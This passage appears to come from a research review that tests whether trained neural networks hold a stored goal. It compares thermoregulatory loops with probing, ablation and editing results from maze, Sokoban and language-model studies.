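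In Virgo and colleagues' version, an observer chooses a good set, the states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the system never leaves once it is there. They prove that an observer can then consistently describe the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more.

The line agent qualifies, for example, when an observer counts positions from 5 to 15 as success and the drift is constant and never stronger than 1 in either direction. An agent that starts between 6 and 14 then always stays there, so the observer can describe it as knowing its position and believing that the drift is no stronger than 1. But another observer could count positions from 0 to 20 as success, and the agent would still qualify. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and regard the good set as something the observer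 imposes, not as a physical property of the agent.

The model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies even to a doorstop, which can count as a good regulator without any internal states that change. The theorem therefore gives researchers no reason to expect a stored goal. It describes a model of the agent's surroundings, and the observer supplies the goal.

The internal model principle is a stronger claim about what is inside a controller. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, describe it as a group of results in control theory. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of disturbances contains a model of whatever produces them. The version they examine assumes that the system eventually reaches its target states from any starting point and stays there. They consider another of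 its assumptions difficult to justify.

A constructed variant of the line agent illustrates such a model. This agent uses both proportional and integral control to return to exactly 10, so part of its push comes from a running total of its past distances from 10. With a drift of +1, that part settles at −1 and cancels the drift. A researcher could therefore read the drift from the agent's internal state. The running total models the disturbance but does not specify where the agent should be.

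This variant does have a fixed reference of 10 in its rule. Researchers have more reason to look for a reference in a network that returns to exactly the same position under every steady drift than in one that only stays nearby. Even then, the reference may not be a separate stored number. In the electronic circuit that Feketa and colleagues built, the settled temperature depended on where the effects of two oscillators cancelled out.

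### How a search can find a goal that is not there

Researchers often look for information in a network with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the activations. Suppose that a probe estimates the line agent's position correctly as

position = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. Subtracting 10 from both sides gives

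distance from 10 = w · a + (b − 10)

The probe for signed distance from 10 (position minus 10) is exactly as accurate as the probe for position, because the two quantities differ by a constant. A probe for signed distance from 3 would be just as accurate. The probe's success therefore shows that the network carries information about position, but not that 10 has a special role in it. A linear probe may fail to read absolute distance, but a more flexible probe could calculate it from position alone.

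Varying the target makes the test more informative. If the target is at 10 in some trials and 16 in others, no single constant converts position into distance from the target, so the probe needs information about both position and target. But if the probe can decode the two separately, it can also subtract one from the other, even if the network never does.

The target may also be readable from a network's activations only because it is part of the input. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a grid with the goal square marked. They used probes to read the goal's approximate location from the activations, but changing the activations in a single layer did not change the model's actions.

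Ablation can produce a different false positive. Suppose both of the line agent's circuits receive the position through a single relay. If a researcher fixes the relay's output at 10, neither circuit responds and the agent drifts away, losing its goal-like behaviour even though the relay never stored a goal. Similarly, inhibiting neurons in the medullary raphe silenced four thermoeffector pathways, but this does not show that the region contained a set point.

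The effect also depends on how the researcher disables the relay. Setting its output to 0 makes the circuits respond as if the agent were at position 0. The circuit that pushes right then produces a push of 4 at every step, and the agent moves right indefinitely, which an observer could mistake for a new goal. To find out what the relay did, the researcher could send the correct position directly to the circuits. If the agent again settles at 14 and 6 under the two drifts, the relay only carried the position.

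A third source of error is a direction in the activations that shifts every response when a researcher adds to it. Suppose the addition makes both circuits receive a position 3 units lower than the true one. They now push left when the true position is above 15 and right when it is below 11, so the agent settles at 17 and 9. Moving a shared reference from 10 to 13 would give the same results, but the addition has changed the measured position and left the thresholds alone. Prostaglandin E2, a common modulator, has a similar effect when it slows the firing of warm-sensitive neurons.

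Other outputs can help distinguish a change to the measurement from a change to the reference. If the network also reports its position using the same signal, changing the measurement makes the report wrong by 3 units, while changing the reference leaves it correct. A report based on a different signal could stay correct even when the measurement has changed, so a correct report is weaker evidence than a wrong one.

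### Tests carried over from physiology

Networks are easier to test than animals. A researcher can record every activation, repeat a trial exactly and reverse any edit. The researcher can also clamp an agent's position by supplying a chosen value at every step, whatever the agent does, whereas clamping an animal's temperature requires heat exchangers.

A researcher who controls the agent's position can measure each circuit's threshold and gain. The researcher needs to record each circuit's output as well as the agent's movement. In the agent with thresholds at 12 and 18, the pushes cancel at position 15, so an observer who saw only the movement would think that both circuits were inactive.

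A researcher cannot distinguish separate loops from a unified controller with dead bands by their thresholds alone, so the researcher should also vary the inputs separately. Suppose the agent senses its position with a camera and a step counter, which normally agree. The circuit that pushes left responds to 0.9 × camera reading + 0.1 × counter reading, and the circuit that pushes right gives each reading a weight of 0.5. If the researcher sets the camera reading to 11 and the counter reading to 1, the left circuit receives 10 and stays inactive. The right circuit receives 6, which is below its threshold of 8, and pushes right by 1. If the researcher sets the camera reading to 15 and the counter reading to 5, the left circuit receives 14 and pushes left by 1, while the right circuit receives 10 and stays inactive.

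A single combined position could explain either trial alone, but no fixed weighting of the two readings explains both. The combined position would have to be 6 in the first trial, which requires a camera weight of 0.5, and 14 in the second, which requires 0.9. The same argument counts against a single integrated temperature in rats. If both circuits used the same weights, the result would not show whether they share a goal, because separate circuits can use the same estimate of position without having a common one.

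The researcher should next edit one circuit at a time and test the agent under loads strong enough to engage the others. Suppose the line agent has a third circuit, which adds a left push of 0.5 for every unit above 20. A drift of +1 never takes the agent that far, even after the researcher has moved the threshold from 12 to 15. With a drift of +5, the agent settles at 21 before this edit and at 22.5 after it. It shifts by only 1.5 units because the third circuit still has its old threshold. If all three circuits had shared one reference, moving that reference by 3 units would have moved the agent from 21 to 24.

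A researcher cannot know in advance how many circuits there are. Testing a wide range of loads makes a missed circuit less likely but cannot rule it out. A part that shifts every response equally under many loads may still be a modulator, so the equal shift supports a shared reference only if the researcher has also checked that the measurement is unchanged.

Animal psychologists use another test, called reward devaluation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. The experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, researchers take this as evidence that a representation of the goal guides it, because a habit would persist longer.

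A researcher could test a network by telling it that the target has moved or no longer matters. The line agent would stay near 10 because its circuits have fixed thresholds. If a network adjusted all its responses at once, without further training, researchers would have a better reason to look for a goal representation. They would still have to check whether each circuit had responded to the new information separately.

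### Limits of the analogy

Thermoeffector loops stay coordinated through feedback from body temperature, and the line agent's circuits through feedback from its position. A network that labels a single photograph gets no such feedback, because its answer does not change the photograph. If its internal parts work together, something other than a shared outside variable must coordinate them.

An AI agent that acts repeatedly and observes the results gets feedback, but this feedback can coordinate only the circuits that respond to changes the other circuits have caused. A researcher can test how much the agent relies on this feedback by replaying fixed inputs, so that its actions do not affect what it senses. If its responses still fit together in ways that the inputs alone do not explain, the coordination comes from inside the network.

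Thermoeffectors seem to have evolved one at a time, whereas most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts many weights together to reduce errors. It can join circuits that evolution might have left separate. For example, it could give a line agent's two circuits a common reference if one adjustment to that reference improved both responses.

The training task therefore matters. If the target was always at 10, fixed thresholds would have been enough, and training would have done little to favor keeping the target separate from the responses. If the target changed from trial to trial and the network had to read its location from the input, every response would have had to depend on that location, and a shared representation would have been a simple way to achieve this. Body temperature regulation is therefore a closer guide to networks trained on one fixed goal than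 to networks that can follow many.

Deciding what counts as a circuit is also harder in a neural network than in the body. Sweat glands and skeletal muscles are separate organs, so physiologists know which outputs to measure. In a network, the same units may contribute to many responses, so researchers have to decide where one circuit ends and another begins, and their choice could make the network look more or less unified.

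Many goals do not involve holding a variable at a level. *The syntax and semantics of goals* uses the example of running the Boston marathon. A runner with this goal trains for months, enters the race and stops at the finish line. The runner is not correcting a drift away from a balance point, and no load error keeps the training going. The runner can also combine this goal with another, such as avoiding injury, and change the training plan to fit both. Separate loops with fixed thresholds can explain how a system returns to the same state after a disturbance, but not how it could plan for a race it has never run.

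## Experiments on trained networks that appear to pursue one goal

Researchers have examined several trained networks to find what produces behaviour that seems to serve one goal. These experiments can point to a single shared representation or to separate circuits with different triggers. They can also reveal several copies of one signal, which are easy to mistake for separate circuits.

### Redundant copies and independent loops

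A network with either redundant copies or independent loops may keep working after a researcher removes one part. Redundant copies carry the same information and become active under the same conditions, while independent loops have different triggers or combine their inputs in different proportions.

The original line agent has two circuits with separate thresholds, at 12 and 8. In a variant constructed for comparison, both circuits use a shared reference, which is the average of three stored copies, each equal to 10. They push when the agent is more than 2 units from that reference.

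| Change | Settles with drift +1 | Settles with drift −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, either agent | 14 | 6 |
| One copy moved from 10 to 13 | 15 | 7 |
| One copy removed from the average | 14 | 6 |
| One loop's threshold moved from 12 to 15 | 17 | 6 |
| Loop that pushes left removed | Never settles | 6 |

Moving one copy by 3 units shifts both resting positions by 1 unit, because the other two copies keep their old value. Moving one loop's threshold by 3 units shifts one resting position by 3 units and doesn't change the other. The agent doesn't need all three copies under either drift, but it needs the left-pushing loop when the drift is to the right.

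### A network drawn to cheese and to a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusted its 3.5 million weights so that it earned more reward. The network received a picture of the maze, moved one square at a time and earned 10 points for reaching the cheese. Across 100,000 randomly generated mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

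When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and headed for the top right corner in others. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple formula based on three distances, including the number of steps from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

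Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues. The straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to matter, although an ideal maze solver would consider only the number of steps. But leaving that distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, so its apparent effect is weak evidence for a separate trigger.

Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking behave somewhat like loops with different triggers. But a single controller that scored both destinations and chose the one with the higher score would also fit this behaviour.

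The researchers then looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. By eye, they found eleven channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels in 200 mazes by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, along with some other information.

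When the researchers edited a single channel, setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The other ten channels still marked the cheese's true position, so one strongly edited channel could outweigh the rest.

But this control was only partial. The edit sometimes had no effect, and places far from the network's usual route to the top right were harder to reach. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of each move along the direct path to every square. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. At 0.695 per move, the network would complete a ten-move path without a detour only 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% at 0.647.

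Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. Those circuits could carry more copies of the same signal or have their own triggers.

The eleven known channels look like redundant copies because they all follow the same object. However, the two scores come from edits of different strengths, 5.5 for the single channel and 1.0 for each of the eleven channels. The researchers also did not report whether different channels matter more in different kinds of maze, which would suggest separate triggers.

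Mini and colleagues also changed the two tendencies separately. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the network ran, which made it less likely to move towards the cheese. A similar edit, based on a maze with a more accessible top right corner, made the network more likely to move towards that corner. Applying both edits together produced both effects.

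The first edit often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. So it seems to change what the network detects rather than how strongly it responds to cheese, much as prostaglandin E2 can alter the measurement of temperature. The edits also worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner.

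### Plans in a box-pushing network

The best evidence for a shared internal representation comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A network that only reacted to its immediate surroundings would often get stuck.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game Sokoban without a built-in model of its rules. It played on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent had three layers and ran through them three times before each move.

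The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet it did much better than a probe that used the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which suggests that it kept improving its plan.

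To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and also added its direction for the first move of the long route. They counted the edits as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random probes of similar size.

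| Layer edited | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's own route are strong in every layer. The results for box routes in the first layer are less convincing, partly because the success rate of the random probes varied by about 14 percentage points. It varied by up to 38 points in other cases. The 200 levels of each type are also rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

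Bush and colleagues edited the layers separately, and changing one layer was often enough to redirect the agent. This fits a single plan that the network refines from layer to layer better than it fits a set of independent loops. In the examples they show, editing a few squares also changed the decoded plan elsewhere on the board.

The edits changed the agent's route, but it still had to put every box on a target to count as successful. The experiment is therefore evidence of a shared plan, not of a stored goal. The board shows where the targets are, and the researchers did not find or edit a signal that made putting boxes there the agent's goal.

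### A preference without a signal for it

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a Sokoban network of the same type and sorts its 96 channels by function. In 59 of them, called path channels, high activation at a square means that the agent or a box will later move from there in a certain direction.

Erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

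The network builds a plan in several steps:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths disagree about a box's next move, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

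When the researchers removed the connections responsible for the last step, both paths stayed active, so the network has an internal mechanism for settling conflicts. In the model of separate thermoeffector loops, by contrast, sweating and shivering influence each other only through body temperature.

The channels still have different roles. Those for the agent's own movement matter only when it is not pushing a box. Editing them forced a different move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the box channels. The rate was lower because the test included moves in which the agent was pushing a box. Different conditions thus engage different parts of a common plan, so different triggers alone do not show that loops are independent.

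Taufeeque and colleagues also found a preference that the path channels do not represent. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step during training, and it usually chooses the shorter of two routes. But the activations along a route do not weaken as the route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because all paths grow at a similar speed and the shorter one connects first. Knowing this, the researchers could make the agent take the longer route.

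Body temperature similarly settles at a level that no part of the system specifies. Taufeeque and colleagues think the part of the network that predicts future reward probably counts active squares in the path channels. If so, a probe for route length might find it there, which could mislead researchers because that count does not choose the route.

The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning an AI system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the network plans internally, but weaker evidence that it has a separate, editable goal, because its targets come from the board and its preference for short routes comes from how paths grow.

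The same planning mechanisms appeared in four more networks trained from different random weights. The classifiers that Rajcic and Søgaard trained on raw weights could miss such a shared mechanism, because it may use different channels in each network. Taufeeque and colleagues instead labelled channels by the future moves each one predicted.

### Compensation after ablation

In an ablation, a researcher removes a component and measures how much the behaviour suffers. This can mislead as a test of what the component does, because other components may make up for the loss.

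McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights. A language model is a network that predicts the next word or piece of a word. Each of its layers affects the scores of the possible next words, either directly or through later layers. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a particular player is known for. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which carries information between words, with that layer's output on other prompts.

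Later layers often restored part of the lost score. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more. Some late layers normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lowered it less after the ablation. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Suppose a component adds 10 points to the correct answer's score. If a researcher removes it and the rest of the network restores 7 points, the score falls by only 3. Removing a component that adds 3 points, with no compensation, would also lower the score by 3, so the researcher could not tell the two components apart from the final score.

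The compensating component is just as easy to misjudge. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller language model. In a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink, the model has to continue with "Mary". It normally copies her name to the output mainly through three attention heads, which are subunits of attention layers. Removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to about 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

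Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component with no function. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, first with the main heads present and then without them, and looks for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. It ranked a backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

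When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, they could no longer find the backups with this method. So the backups respond to the loss of a particular circuit, not to damage in general. But researchers have to know the main circuit before they can find its backups this way, which is a problem if they are trying to find out what produces an apparent goal.

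The name "backup" suggests that a component switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the compensation is already present in the undamaged network. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much later components contributed. Within the normal range of the signal, they describe the contribution as

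E = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal, from +1 in the undamaged network to −1 when it is fully reversed. The gain, γ, is constant, and "own" is the contribution when λ is zero. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal, and its opposition fades as the signal gets weaker. Of 81 components, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of these gains were negative.

This is close to the equation for a thermoeffector. A network may therefore not need a mechanism that detects damage in order to compensate for it, just as the skin vessels can make up for missing sweat without one. Unlike a thermoeffector, however, the later component does not form a feedback loop, because it cannot change the earlier one's output during the same pass through the network.

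The two accounts of backups are also more compatible than they seem. If a component contributes 2 on its own and has a gain of −2, its total contribution in the undamaged network (λ = 1) is 2 − 2 = 0, so it looks dormant. It contributes 2 when λ falls to 0, and 4 when λ falls to −1. A fixed gain can therefore look like a switch to a researcher who compares only the intact and ablated networks. Ahmad and colleagues also tested intermediate strengths, and their lines predicted the results reasonably well, though they caution that another smooth curve might also fit.

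Components compensate in different ways. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two attention heads that normally hold back the predicted name accounted for 39% of the repair in the Mary and John task, through a different mechanism from the backup heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced some repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the combined signal and can amplify whatever remains after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect they checked, so its importance seems to vary with the task or the method.

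Behaviour may survive a single ablation because of redundant copies, a backup, the release of an opposing signal or simple rescaling. It may also survive because the network has independent loops and the test did not engage the one the researcher removed. Ablating components together shows which of them compensate for each other. Varying the task as well would show whether they have different triggers. Physiologists face a similar problem when a rat with a preoptic lesion still finds a comfortable temperature.

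### How far the findings extend to language models

Arithmetic is the clearest case of components with different triggers in language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposed that models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. According to the summary of this work in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), some neurons respond when the result is in a certain range, and others when the two numbers are equal or the digits follow a pattern. Removing the arithmetic neurons severely damages arithmetic but affects many other abilities much less.

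Neurons with different triggers may still belong to a common procedure. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999. This neuron could be one rule of thumb among many, or the part of a digit-by-digit method that handles a 9 in the hundreds place, though the evidence for a digit-by-digit method is preliminary. In either case, the neurons are not control loops, because they contribute to a single answer and get no feedback from it.

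Rhyming comes closer to pursuing a goal, since a model writing the second line of a couplet has to end on a suitable word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In every family, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the break between the lines, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B, with 27 billion weights, depended on them. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

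In the other models, the probe falsely indicated a plan at that position. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer of the rhyme to five attention heads, which recovered about 90% of the effect at the line break. This is good evidence for a shared route, but the experiment does not show whether the heads carry copies of one signal or different parts of it.

The other models could still plan at a different point. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending direct attention back to the first line's rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some signs of planning even in its smallest models, and stronger signs in larger models and those trained to follow instructions. It also notes that different models use different positions, so an edit at one position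 cannot rule out planning at others.

These experiments support applying the same methods to language models, but not assuming that language models have the same internal design. The maze and Sokoban networks have a few million weights or few enough channels to inspect by hand, and their activations preserve the layout of the board. Researchers usually have no such map for a language model. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model agent encoded its own position and the goal's position coarsely and nonlinearly, so a linear probe could miss them. When the model reasoned before moving, its activations contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

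Editing one layer did not change this agent's actions, perhaps because later layers of a language model can retrieve the goal again from the instructions. The agent also may not have used the edited information at all. Editing the location in several layers at once, and then also blocking access to the original text, would help distinguish these explanations.
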